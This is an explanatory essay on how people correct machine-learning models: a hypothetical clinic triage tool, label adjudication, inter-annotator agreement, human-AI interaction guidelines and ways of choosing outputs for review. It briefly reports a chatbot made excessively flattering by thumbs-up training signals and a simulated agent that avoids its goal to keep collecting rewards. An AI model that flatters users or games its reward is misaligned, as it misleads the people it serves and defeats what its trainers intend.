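# How people correct machine-learning models, and how their disagreements are settled

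## What a correction loop is

A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Such programs make mistakes that nobody can list in advance, so organisations that rely on one often have people check its outputs and correct the wrong ones. Developers keep the corrections because each corrected output is a new example. A *correction loop* is a repeated cycle in which people judge a model's outputs and developers use those judgements to change or test the model. One pass, from model output to updated model, is a *round*. Preference training, which developers use to shape chatbots, follows the same cycle, except that people choose the better of two answers instead of correcting an output.

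### One message, one round

A hypothetical clinic receives 1,000 patient messages in a week. A model marks each one as urgent or not urgent, and nurses first phone the patients whose messages it marked urgent.

One message comes from a man who has felt dizzy since he started new tablets and nearly fell that morning. He asks whether he should keep taking them. The model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the clinic treats scores of 0.5 or higher as urgent. This message scores 0.35, so the output is "not urgent".

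A nurse opens the message and sees the model's suggested label beside the text. A suggested label that appears before the person decides is a *pre-label*. The nurse is a *reviewer*, a person who checks an output that a model has already produced. *Annotator* is a broader term for any person or model that assigns a label, rating or preference to an item. An annotator can work from the message alone, without seeing the model's output. The nurse thinks a near-fall matters, so she changes the label to "urgent".

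A second nurse checks some of the messages, including this one. He leaves the label at "not urgent", since dizziness is a common side effect and the man did not fall. The clinic now has two labels for one message and has to settle on one. It could use *aggregation*, which means combining the labels by a formula without discussion, for example by asking a third nurse and taking the majority. Or it could use *adjudication*, in which the annotators discuss the case or another judge decides. This clinic sends disputed messages to a doctor. She sees that the tablets lower blood pressure, thinks the man may well fall next time, and decides on "urgent".

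The doctor's decision becomes the *reference label*, which the developers will treat as correct. It may still be wrong, because she was also in a hurry and nobody checks her decision.

A nurse phones the man before lunch. At the end of the month, the developers add his message and its reference label to the training data, train a new version of the model and run it on the next batch, which completes the round. If the training worked, the next message from a dizzy patient who nearly fell will score above 0.5.

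### Fixing, training and measuring

The clinic can use the doctor's decision to fix this output, to train the next model, and to measure how good the current model is. Each use has different requirements for a label, but people who run correction loops easily forget this because the label looks the same in the database for every use.

A label that corrects an output only has to be right for one patient, and the reviewer may draw on anything she knows. Suppose a patient writes that she has had a slight temperature since yesterday, and the nurse marks the message urgent because she remembers the patient's kidney transplant. The label is right for this patient but misleading as a training example. The model receives the message without the medical file, so it may learn to score slight temperatures too high for everybody. Training can absorb some misleading examples. *Power to the People* (Amershi,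 Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a survey of how users teach learning systems, notes that most such systems are robust to the occasional human error.

Label errors are a bigger problem when measuring a model. If 20 of 1,000 reference labels are wrong, a model that gets every message right will score 98%, and one that repeats the annotators' mistakes will score higher.

Checking only some of a model's outputs is a bigger problem than wrong labels, because it can make a measurement badly wrong even when every label is correct. Suppose the nurses have time to check only the 100 messages, out of 1,000, that the model marked urgent. They overturn 30 of them, and they are right every time. A manager who divides 30 errors by 1,000 messages will report that the model is 97% accurate. But nobody checked the other 900 messages. If 30 of those were urgent, the model made 60 errors and its accuracy is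 94%. Worse, the model missed 30 of the clinic's 100 urgent messages that week. More careful checking of the 100 flagged messages would not have revealed the missed ones.

Even when a nurse does read all 1,000, the pre-labels may influence her, because she may let one stand when she is unsure. Her label then matches the model's output partly because she saw that output, which makes the model look better than it is. To fix both problems, the clinic can use a *blind sample*, a set of messages picked at random that annotators label without seeing the model's output. The developers also have to keep those messages out of the training data. Otherwise they measure how well the model has fitted old messages instead of how well it will do on next week's.

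### Where the idea comes from

Researchers usually cite Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) for the loop. The paper proposed that users train a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories), view its classifications and correct them. Ware, Frank and colleagues had used the phrase earlier, in *Interactive machine learning* (2000), but for a visual interface on which people built classifiers themselves, often without a learning algorithm.

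Fails and Olsen built Crayons for designers who knew nothing about machine learning but wanted a computer to pick out something in a camera image, such as a hand. A companion paper from the same year, *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, describes the procedure. The designer paints a few pixels as "skin" and a few as "background". The tool then trains a classifier, ideally within one to three seconds, and overlays its label for every pixel on the image. In the paper's example, the first classifier labels too much of the hand as background. The designer paints more skin where it failed, but the next classifier mislabels some of the background as skin. The designer corrects that too, and the third classifier is good enough.

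Fails and Olsen tested the tool by timing five briefly trained users on four problems. The skin-finding problem took just over five minutes on average, and the laser-spot problem took 39 seconds. They estimated that programming the same work by hand would take days to months. Users who checked the result after painting a little were faster than those who painted a lot between checks. Fails and Olsen acknowledge that a trial with five people is very small.

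How they decided that a user had finished is more interesting here than the times. They did not score the classifier on the users' paint, since designers paint only the pixels that need correcting. They labelled every pixel by hand beforehand and had each user carry on until the classifier matched 98% of those labels. So training labels and measuring labels were separate from the start. (The measuring labels did cover the same images that the users trained on, so the 98% is no guide to new images. Fails and Olsen were content with that: if the classifier failed on a new image, the designer could just paint again.)

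In 2014, Amershi and colleagues surveyed this work and compared it with the ordinary way of building a model, using the example of a project to group proteins by structure. The machine-learning experts produced a grouping and met the biochemists, who objected that certain proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The experts then adjusted the parameters and brought a new grouping to the next meeting. Each cycle was long, the model could change drastically between meetings, and the biochemists could change it only through the machine-learning experts. In interactive machine learning, updates are rapid (the model changes as soon as the user responds), focused (one aspect of it changes) and incremental (the change is small). This lets users with no training in machine learning steer the model by trial and error.

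The invented clinic is much closer to the protein project than to Crayons, and I suspect most labelling operations are.

A nurse there who corrects a label sees no effect until the next month's model arrives, and by then she cannot connect the effect to her correction. Crayons shows users the effect of a wrongly painted pixel within seconds and lets them undo it.

### How people actually teach

Amershi and colleagues survey only systems whose users know they are teaching, which excludes, for instance, websites that adapt to a visitor's clicks. Even deliberate teachers do not behave as the algorithms assume.

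Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) had people train a simulated agent to bake a cake. Users set the value of each reward by dragging a mouse up or down, and they could attach a reward to a particular object. The experimenters said that users could not direct the agent's next action, but people tried to anyway. They rewarded an empty bowl that the agent had not touched because they wanted the agent to pick it up. The algorithm treated every reward as feedback on past actions, so it wrongly processed these rewards as praise. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the interface and the algorithm to accept guidance about future actions, the agent learned significantly better.

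They also noticed that people give far more positive rewards than negative ones. Knox and Stone (2012) found that this can lead an agent to avoid the goal its user is teaching. In one of their tasks, the user guided a simulated frog to water. Reaching the water ends both the episode and the rewards. If the user keeps rewarding the frog along the way, an algorithm that maximises total long-term reward can collect more by never reaching the water.

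Clicks on the clinic's two buttons are easy to misread in the same way. If a nurse wants a patient phoned today because the office closes tomorrow, her only option is to press "urgent", and the developers will later read her click as a judgment about the message itself.

Training a model also changes the person who trains it. Amershi and colleagues report on the Wekinator, which musicians use to train a computer to turn gestures into sounds. A professional cellist who was training it to recognise her bowing discovered that she bowed less precisely than she had believed. Students who used it learned to give clearer examples, and some adjusted their goals to suit what the system could do. That may be fine for a musician, but it can mislead anyone measuring the model, since a user who has lowered her goals to fit the model will find fewer errors in it.

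### Measuring agreement between annotators

After a clinic has annotators label a blind sample, it needs to check whether the labels are good, but it has no answer sheet to compare them with. The usual substitute is to measure *inter-annotator agreement*, which is how often two people give the same label when they label the same messages separately. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, explains that if different people following the same written guidelines give different labels, the labelling process is unreliable and nobody should expect its results to be correct.

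The raw percentage flatters the annotators, because two people will agree on many items by luck, and on a great many when one label is rare. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how much the annotators agreed beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have agreed beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

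Suppose two nurses label the clinic's 1,000 messages independently. Each marks 10% of them urgent, and they agree on 90%. Those figures fix the whole table:

| | Nurse B: urgent | Nurse B: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurse A: urgent** | 50 | 50 |
| **Nurse A: not urgent** | 50 | 850 |

Chance agreement is how often the nurses would agree if each assigned her usual share of labels without reading the messages. Both would say "urgent" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the messages and "not urgent" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they would agree on 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The table shows why kappa is so much lower than 90%. Of the 150 messages that at least one nurse marked urgent, both nurses marked only 50 urgent.

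Whether 0.44 is acceptable depends on the standard used. It is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement on shoulder injuries, uses that scale but acknowledges that its categories are arbitrary. On McHugh's stricter scale, as reported in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability in the context of Sysmex UN2000 detection*, 0.44 is "weak". According to Artstein, researchers in computational linguistics generally want more than 0.8.

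The result also depends on how one defines chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare kappa with an older coefficient, S, which assumes that annotators acting by chance would use every label equally often. With two labels, chance agreement is then 0.5, and the same two nurses would score 0.8. This assumption makes little sense for a clinic where nine messages in ten are routine, but a reader who sees only "chance-corrected agreement: 0.8" could not tell that the score relies on it.

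Rare labels can produce much larger gaps between percentage agreement and kappa. Artstein considers a text of some 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 belong to passages that rename a gene. If two annotators each picked out 200, with none in common, they would still agree on about 98% of the text, but their kappa would be slightly below zero. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports a similar gap in practice. Eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records, and on one item they had 97% agreement but a kappa of 0.027 (in Fleiss's version, for more than two raters).

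High agreement, even by kappa, does not show that the labels are right. Disagreement does prove error, at least where a message has one right label. The two nurses differ on 100 messages, and one of them must be wrong each time, so their average accuracy cannot be above 95%. But two observers who agree may share a prejudice and both be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio point out. If both nurses learned on the same ward that dizziness from new tablets is nothing to worry about, they will both mark the dizzy man's message "not urgent", and their kappa will go up. To catch that mistake, the clinic would need evidence from outside the two sets of labels, such as a record of which patients ended up in hospital that week.

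## What the Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction ask of a correctable system

The nurse corrects the dizzy man's message on a screen, and if she can't find the button or doesn't know what it does, the clinic will get fewer and worse corrections. The best-known design standard for such screens is *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019). Most of the team worked at Microsoft, and Saleema Amershi had also led the 2014 survey of interactive machine learning. The paper proposes 18 rules, about ten of which bear on correction.

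### How the team arrived at 18

Amershi and colleagues began with 168 pieces of advice from industry guidelines, public articles and research papers. Three of the researchers sorted the advice into 35 concepts. They then threw out concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), applied to only one kind of product, or were not specific to AI. This left 20 draft guidelines.

Eleven team members then tested the drafts on 13 products, looking for places where a product followed or broke them. They merged drafts that overlapped and dropped some that they could rarely observe. They also split any draft that contained an "and", so that a designer could check each requirement separately. One draft had covered invoking, dismissing and correcting the system together, and splitting it gave correction its own guideline. This process produced 18 guidelines.

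The main test involved 49 people who design or study user interfaces, most of them employees of one large software company. Each examined an AI feature in one of 20 popular products, such as an email filter or a route planner. For every guideline, they had to give examples of the product applying or violating it, or explain why it did not apply. They produced 785 usable examples:

| Practitioners' judgement | Examples |
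|---|---|
| Product applies the guideline | 313 |
| Product violates it | 277 |
| Neutral | 89 |
| Guideline does not apply | 106 |

Popular products broke the guidelines nearly as often as they followed them. Violations clearly outnumbered applications for three guidelines that matter to a reviewer: telling users how well the system works, explaining its outputs, and giving users general controls.

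The team arrived at the 785 examples through a small correction exercise. One member checked the answers for duplicates and misreadings, and a second checked the first member's work. The two disagreed on 14 examples, which the team deleted. That does little harm to a count of 785, but a clinic can't discard a patient's case because two nurses disagree about it.

Finally, 11 experts compared the old and new wording of nine guidelines that the team had rewritten after the study. They preferred the new wording for all but one.

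### Fixing the message on the screen

G9, "Support efficient correction", means that users should be able to easily edit an output or recover from it when the system is wrong. One practitioner praised a navigation app that let users drag the marker for their parked car to the right spot. Another faulted an activity tracker that let users delete a wrong step count but not change it. In the clinic, one click by the nurse should change the label and move the dizzy man up the list of patients to phone, because changing the label alone won't get him called any sooner.

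G10 is "Scope services when in doubt". A system that is unsure what the user wants should ask, or do less. For example, an autocomplete tool can offer three or four words instead of inserting one. The team merged an earlier draft guideline about falling back to a human into G10. An email filter in the study, similar to the clinic's tool, failed to follow G10. A practitioner complained that it never showed uncertainty about a message or asked for help with one.

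The clinic could follow G10 by treating scores between 0.3 and 0.7 as doubtful and showing those messages without a pre-label. The dizzy man's message scored 0.35, so the nurse would have read it without "not urgent" beside it. This only helps when the score reflects the doubt, though. If the model had scored the message 0.02, it would have gone to the bottom of the queue with the requests for repeat prescriptions.

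Explanations come under G11, "Make clear why the system did what it did". The practitioner who tested that email filter could not tell whether it had demoted a message because of the sender, the content or something else. Another filter listed the factors it used but not how much each one counted. Suppose the clinic's tool could show that the phrase "started new tablets" had lowered the man's score, because most messages with that phrase are routine questions. The nurse would then see that the model had given too little weight to the near-fall. An explanation can also lead a reviewer to leave a wrong label unchanged, which is one of several ways suggestions sway people.

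G2, "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", is harder to follow than it looks. In the week when the model wrongly flagged 30 messages and missed another 30, a notice reading "94% accurate" would have been true but nearly useless. A nurse needs to know that three in ten flagged messages are not urgent and that about one in thirty unflagged messages is urgent. The second figure has to come from something like a blind sample, so a designer who wants to follow G2 depends on somebody else having measured the model properly.

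### One message or every message

People who tested the guidelines kept confusing settings with correction and feedback. In the internal test, several team members counted a settings page as a way of correcting an output. The team added the word "global" to the guideline about settings, but practitioners in the larger study still confused feedback with settings six times.

The team rewrote G15 and G17 again. G15 became "Encourage granular feedback", which covers what a user tells the system about particular outputs during ordinary use. G17, "Provide global controls", covers settings that change how the system behaves everywhere. The experts preferred the old wording of G15, but the team kept the new wording because nine of the 11 experts found the new pair easy to tell apart.

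The clinic's transplant patient shows why the distinction matters. The nurse marked her slight temperature urgent because any raised temperature in a transplant patient is urgent. If the tool accepts rules and can look up who has had a transplant, the clinic can enter this rule once and have it apply to the next such patient. If the tool only accepts labels, the nurse must label each case herself and hope that the model learns the rule from messages that don't mention transplants.

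The opposite mistake is to change a setting when only one output was wrong. A nurse who is tired of false alarms might raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. Every urgent message that scores between the two would then go unflagged, for her and her colleagues.

Feedback also differs from correction in the sense of G9, although many interfaces offer one button for both. One practitioner asked a voice assistant for a reminder and removed it straight away, but had no way to report what was wrong with it, so the developers learned little. A thumbs-down button usually tells the developers about a bad answer but leaves the user stuck with it. The clinic's label button both makes the correction and sends feedback, which is convenient for the nurse but also lets labels meant for one patient into the training data.

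### After the click

Four more guidelines concern what the system does with corrections over time.

Under G13, "Learn from user behavior", a system should adapt to what people do as well as to what they tell it. One practitioner guessed that an email filter judged importance by how long they spent reading and replying. The clinic's model could likewise learn from which patients the nurses phone first, without anyone having to supply labels. But the nurses first phone the patients whose messages the model has flagged, so the model would partly be learning from its own flags.

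Under G16, "Convey the consequences of user actions", a system should tell users what their click will do. A music service in the study showed a pop-up saying that the listener would now get more songs like the one just liked. For the clinic, a decent message would be: "Moved to the top of today's list. This label will help train next month's model."

The developers can't promise that the tool will flag dizzy patients from now on, because one label goes into training with thousands of others, and its effect on the next dizzy patient depends on all of them. Amershi and colleagues foresaw this conflict between G13 and G16, noting that when a system learns with a complex model, its designers may struggle to tell users what their actions will change. Fails and Olsen's Crayons avoided the problem by retraining within seconds, so users could see the effects of their corrections.

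G14 is "Update and adapt cautiously". A shopper in the study had been looking at tennis balls, clicked on one camera, and saw all the recommendations switch to electronics. In the clinic the disruption would come once a month, with the new model. Even if it makes fewer errors than the old one, it may make them on messages that the nurses had stopped checking because the old model always got them right. (Researchers can measure how compatible two versions of a model are in this sense.)

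G18, "Notify users about changes", offers a modest remedy. The clinic tells the nurses that a new model is running and where it behaves differently. Users of a music service got no such notice, and one complained that the recommendations had "a slightly different feel" every week.

### Testing the guidelines on users

The 2019 study tested whether design professionals could recognise the guidelines in products, but not whether users benefited from them. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, including Amershi, examined that question in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023).

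They ran a separate 2×2 experiment for each guideline, varying whether a product followed the guideline and how well it performed. Participants recruited online each read short descriptions of two invented office products that differed only in whether they followed the guideline. Half the descriptions also said that the product made mistakes but worked well "most of the time", and the other half said that it worked well only "sometimes". Each participant saw just one of these performance levels. Participants rated each product on 13 seven-point scales, such as how much they would trust it and how much in control they would feel, then chose the one they would rather use.

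Li and colleagues measured effects with generalised eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings explained by whether the guideline was followed. They counted 0.02 as small, 0.13 as medium and 0.26 as large.

| Guideline | What the compliant product offered | Preferred it | Some effects on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| G9, correction | Editing a suggested slide layout | 56 of 60 | Control 0.32, trust 0.20, reliability 0.19 |
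| G10, doubt | A list of words when unsure | 62 of 66 | Control 0.20, perceived performance 0.15 |
| G11, explanation | An explanation of suggested charts | 64 of 65 | Perceived performance 0.15, trust 0.14 |
| G13, learning | Layouts based on past behaviour | 49 of 60 | Usefulness 0.17 |
| G14, caution | Changing part of a menu, not all of it | 55 of 68 | Control 0.09, less uncertainty 0.08 |
| G15, feedback | An option to comment on suggested charts | 60 of 66 | Small on every scale except expected harm |
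| G17, settings | Marking contacts as always important | 58 of 65 | Control 0.10, usefulness 0.06 |
| G18, notice | A message when email sorting changes | 61 of 68 | Security 0.04, control 0.03 |

The rows aren't comparable because each experiment used its own scenario, and Li and colleagues warn against ranking the guidelines by these numbers. The 0.32 for control reflects how much people disliked being unable to edit a slide layout, and doesn't show that correction matters ten times as much as notice of changes.

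Li and colleagues discarded the data for G2 and G16, so both are missing. For G16, the product that followed the guideline displayed a message after a user clicked "like" or "dislike", while the other product's button briefly changed colour. Most participants thought the colour change also conveyed the consequences of the click, and 17 of 62 preferred it.

The G2 experiment failed. It introduced one product's slide designs as ones "you might like" and the other's as ones "you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell the descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but did not read it as a hint about how well the product worked. Yet the 2019 paper illustrates G2 with the same sort of hedge, a music service's "we think you'll like", which a practitioner had rated as a clear application of the guideline. Most users apparently miss a hedge that professionals find when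 they are looking for one, so the clinic should give its nurses numbers for how well the system works.

The successful experiments measured what people thought of a product after reading a paragraph about it. For G15, the paragraph mentioned an option to give feedback, and 21 participants inferred that the product would learn from it and adapt. But a company could offer that option and still ignore all the feedback. For G11, the scenario said that an explanation was available but didn't include it, and trust went up. Li and colleagues find this worrying because it suggests that people may trust a system more for having an explanation, even a poor one.

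The product's performance hardly changed the results, perhaps because reading one sentence about mistakes is very different from experiencing them, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge. One exception was G13, where signs of learning made people somewhat more willing to use a product that performed badly. A clinic might want its nurses to be this patient with a model, provided that the model really is learning.

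Averages also hid differences between users. In *Diverse Humans and Human-AI Interaction*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the responses of 1,016 participants by cognitive style, such as whether someone avoids risk or prefers to learn by tinkering. Following a guideline sometimes helped people with different styles equally and sometimes helped one group more. In some cases, a gap between groups remained even when the product followed the guideline. Anderson and colleagues found such patterns in 15 of the 16 experiments. A nurse who avoids unfamiliar buttons and one who tries them all may therefore get quite different use out of the same correction screen.

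### What the guidelines leave out

Neither study tested whether corrections made a model better. People can like a feedback button and use it constantly, yet make the model worse. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, describe a 2025 case in which OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and that a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had contributed. But they also cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2023) in which feedback on particular components of a system trained it better than feedback on its overall output. This supports the "granular" in G15, though the result concerns training, not interfaces.

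The 2019 team also left out advice about the inner workings of the model, because nobody can tell by looking at a screen whether developers followed it. One example is the principle that a system should choose actions by weighing their benefits and drawbacks under uncertainty, which comes from a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz, a member of the 2019 team.

This omission is serious for the clinic. Suppose that missing an urgent message is nine times as bad as making a needless phone call, and that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that 35% of messages scoring 0.35 are urgent. The expected harm is then 9p for leaving a message with score p unflagged and 1 − p for flagging it, so flagging is better when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1. The clinic's threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad, and good interface design would not have revealed this. With a threshold of 0.1, the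 model would have flagged the dizzy man's message, which scored 0.35, along with many from patients who didn't need a call.

The evidence may not apply to clinics. Amershi and colleagues expected that high-risk fields such as robot-assisted surgery might need specialised guidelines. Li and colleagues left healthcare out of their scenarios because they thought experts, not consumers, should evaluate products that can do extreme harm.

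The biggest gap for correction loops, though, is that the guidelines are written for a single user. Under G9, the first nurse can easily change "not urgent" to "urgent", and the second can just as easily change it back. If the tool stores only the latest label, the last nurse to change it settles the disagreement. G13 could make this worse, because a tool that personalised its labels would learn to flag dizzy patients for the first nurse but not for the second. Both nurses would be content with the tool, but how soon a patient got a call would depend on who was on shift.

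Amershi and colleagues encountered disagreement in their own study. One practitioner thought that social bias could not arise in a navigation app, while another pointed out that the same kind of app assumed all its users could walk at a healthy person's pace. The team concluded that designers need a diverse set of evaluators to spot such problems. That advice is sensible, but the guidelines contain nothing on what to do when evaluators disagree.

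### Revisions for chatbots and agents

Microsoft's web page *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* still presents the original 18 guidelines as best practices and credits the 2019 paper. Most extensions have come from outside Microsoft. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, 2024) offers six principles for systems that produce text or images. Three reinterpret known problems, and three address features specific to generative systems.

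In a joint project with the online marketplace eBay, Frik and colleagues studied how companies collect feedback. They consider G15 too vague to build from. Amershi and colleagues want users to be able to give feedback, but a designer also has to decide where to put the button and what the label next to it should say. Of the 40 products with generative features that Frik and colleagues inspected, eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Many of the others used a slightly altered version of a generic satisfaction form or bug report.

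They then tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, and the earlier confusion between one output and the whole system recurred. Users disagreed about whether a thumbs-down below an answer referred to that answer or to the feature in general. Some also saw the thumbs as only a vote and looked elsewhere to report serious problems, such as a harmful answer. Thirteen people are too few to show how common these interpretations are, but a developer who trains on every thumbs-down as a rejection of a single answer will misinterpret some of them.

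In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2019 guidelines suit bounded tasks such as search and recommendation but do not fully cover agents, which take many steps on their own and remember earlier sessions. They derived 14 principles from 106 papers published since 2019 and refined them by trying them out on current agents. Several concern correction. Users should be able to override an agent at any point. Designers should put more effort into preventing serious errors than minor ones, which brings back some of the weighing of consequences that the 2019 team had set aside. When something goes wrong, the agent and the user should share the work of repair, so that the user can correct the agent's interpretation or rephrase the request.

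The guidelines' most debatable principle puts consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy, on the grounds that people can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. That seems right for a writing assistant. In the clinic, a model that always misses dizzy patients is easier to work around than one that misses patients at random, but only after somebody notices the pattern. Until then, dizzy patients are left waiting every week. A strict reading of the principle would also count against retraining, since each new model changes the errors nurses have learned to expect.

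Zhu and colleagues describe repair as shared between an agent and its user. Neither their work nor the 2019 guidelines cover what to do when two users want opposite repairs.

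## Choosing which outputs people review

A correction screen only helps with messages that somebody opens. A clinic with 1,000 messages a week and few nurses has to decide which ones to check, and checking only the 100 messages that the model marked urgent left 30 urgent ones unread among the other 900. Developers usually choose by one of four signals:

| Signal | What goes in | What people review | What they miss |
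|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The model's score for each output | Outputs the model was unsure about | Errors with confident scores |
| Disagreement | Two or more models' outputs for the same item | Items on which the outputs differ | Errors that the models share |
| Suspected label errors | Stored labels and a model's scores for the same items | Labels that the scores contradict | Wrong labels that the model has learned to repeat |
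| Complaints | Reports, thumbs-down clicks, angry replies | Outputs that users objected to | Errors that users didn't notice or report |

### What a review is worth

A review costs the same whether or not the output is wrong, but it only prevents harm if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices. The expected saving is therefore the probability of error, times the cost of an error, times the chance that the reviewer catches it. A review pays for itself when

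(probability of error) × (cost of error) × (chance of catching it) > cost of review.

Suppose an error costs the clinic $20, a nurse catches 75% of the errors she sees, and a review costs $1.50. The threshold is 1.50 / (20 × 0.75) = 0.10, so the clinic should review any message whose label has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the model's scores are accurate probabilities, the clinic should review every message scoring between 0.1 and 0.9. The dizzy man's message scored 0.35 and was labeled "not urgent", so the label had a 35% chance of being wrong, well above the threshold.

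Which outputs are worth reviewing depends heavily on the cost of an error, and false alarms and misses rarely cost the same. If a needless phone call costs $20 and a missed urgent message costs nine times as much, or $180, the threshold for reviewing messages marked "not urgent" drops to about 1.1%. About 3.3% of the clinic's unflagged messages were urgent. Reviewing one would save $4.50 on average, three times the cost of the review, so the nurses should read all 900. If a miss cost only $20, the average saving would be $0.50, less than the cost of the review, and the nurses should leave the average unflagged message alone.

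The rule doesn't account for labels that reviewers make worse. If a nurse wrongly changes 1% of the correct labels she sees, the threshold rises from 10% to about 11%. The rule also leaves out any benefit to the next model from a corrected label. But it is hard to use mainly because nobody knows the probability that a given message is labeled wrongly. The four signals are different ways of guessing that probability.

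### Low confidence

The easiest way to guess which outputs need review is to use the model's own confidence score. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues (2021) in which people relabelled only the items a language model was least confident about, which cut labelling costs by 50% to 96%.

*Active learning* applies the same idea to training. Developers ask people to label the items the model should learn most from, often those it is least sure about. These are not always the items that most need correction. If 50 uncertain messages are all about the same new prescription form, labelling five may teach the model nearly as much as labelling all 50, but all 50 patients still need their messages labelled correctly this week.

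Selection by confidence misses the model's confident errors, such as a message about a near-fall that scores 0.02. Developers can *calibrate* the scores, which means adjusting them so that about 2% of the messages scoring 0.02 really are urgent. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) recommends the same step for models that look for wrong labels. But calibration only makes the scores right on average, so a dozen near-falls can still score 0.02 alongside thousands of repeat prescriptions.

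### Disagreement between models

Yi uses agreement between models rather than any model's confidence. The material was French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, which list doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours. Two models from different companies transcribe the same page. The system accepts a field if their text matches, and otherwise a person looks at the page and both versions and decides. A second pair of models and a second person repeat the process, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

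Yi tested this on one page with about 380 fields, using a reference transcription that two people had made without any model's help. Yi measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of all words in the reference.

| Stage | Word error rate | Fields reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, unaided | 4.4% to 14.1% | none |
| First pair and first person | 3.0% | 70 |
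| Second pair and second person | 0.8% | 100 |
| Final reviewer | 0.3% | 16 |

People did 186 field reviews across the three stages, about half the number needed to check every field once. The second person was also the final reviewer, so the last check was not independent.

Yi then used the method to build a benchmark of 13,595 fields. The first two people reviewed 1,601 and 1,857 conflicts, and the final reviewer corrected 991 fields. These numbers are low partly because the material was easy. Yi had kept only 60 of 210 columns of print, dropping those that were very dense or on which the models agreed too little, and this raised agreement from 75–80% to 86–88%. Yi also had people check 60 randomly chosen fields on which the models had agreed, and they found no errors. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even with a true error rate of nearly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no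 errors about one time in twenty.

The two errors left on the test page show how checking for agreement can miss mistakes. The name "Taibout" was split across two lines, and its hyphen looked like a faded letter, so three of the four models read "Taitbout". The first pair of models agreed on this reading, so no one reviewed it. The second pair disagreed, but the reviewer also chose "Taitbout", so the two pairs' results matched. In the other error, three models missed the faint accent on "Douvillé" and the fourth skipped the entry.

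Yi estimates the risk of a shared error by multiplying the two models' error rates. For the first pair this gives 0.087 × 0.044, or about 0.4%. Multiplying is only valid if the models err independently, which they clearly did not on "Taibout". Two models that misread a name will often misread it differently, so their disagreement can reveal the error. But if both are wrong about a two-way label, such as whether a message is urgent, they must agree.

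Suppose the clinic runs two models, each 90% accurate, and accepts every label they agree on. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of messages. The second column shows the figures if both are wrong on 5% instead.

| Per 1,000 messages | Independent errors | Both wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Models disagree, nurse reviews | 180 | 100 |
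| Accepted without review | 820 | 900 |
| Share of accepted labels that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

With the second pair, the nurses do little more than half the work, but five times as many errors get through. A manager who judged the system by workload would pick the worse pair. Yi expects human effort to fall as models improve, because better models will agree more often. They probably will, but models also agree more when they become more alike, so a lower workload doesn't show that the models have improved. Real models do share many mistakes. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), which uses two confident models to find wrong labels in existing datasets, also notes that the method works better when the models are more independent.

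### Suspected errors in existing labels

The clinic can also use a model to look for the wrong ones among its thousands of stored labels. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the best-known method.

Developers first score each message with a model that did not train on it. They usually do this by splitting the data into parts, training on all but one and scoring the part left out. They then set each label's threshold to the average probability the model gives that label across the messages carrying it. A message is suspect if the model's probability for a label it doesn't carry reaches that label's threshold.

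Suppose messages labelled "urgent" get an average probability of 0.7 for "urgent", and messages labelled "not urgent" get an average of 0.9 for "not urgent". Each average serves as the threshold for its label. A message labelled "not urgent" is suspect if the model gives it a 0.75 probability of being urgent, but not if the probability is 0.6, because that is below the 0.7 threshold even though the model would have marked the message urgent. Separate thresholds prevent a model's overconfidence about one label from making every other label look suspect.

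The dizzy man's message would not be flagged, whichever nurse's label was used. If the label is "urgent", the model's score of 0.65 for "not urgent" is below the threshold of 0.9. If the label is "not urgent", the model's score of 0.35 for "urgent" is below the threshold of 0.7.

Northcutt and colleagues reported that their method beat seven others on CIFAR, a standard collection of small images. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label, not on the particular item. This assumption fails when nurses have all learned to dismiss dizziness, because their errors are concentrated in one kind of message. A model trained on their labels also learns to dismiss dizziness, so it scores the wrong labels as likely to be correct.

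A much larger test found this problem too. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven student volunteers check the labels of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, which took about two years. On the 40,000 test pages, 11.8% of labels were wrong or doubtful. They then ran confident learning with eleven models. It found between 10.5% and 22.8% of these bad labels, and roughly half of the pages it flagged were labelled correctly. The most accurate model found the fewest bad labels. Nearly a third of the pages labelled "letter" had bad labels, but the method caught only about one in eight of them. Most of the mislabelled "letter" pages that the team could relabel were memos.

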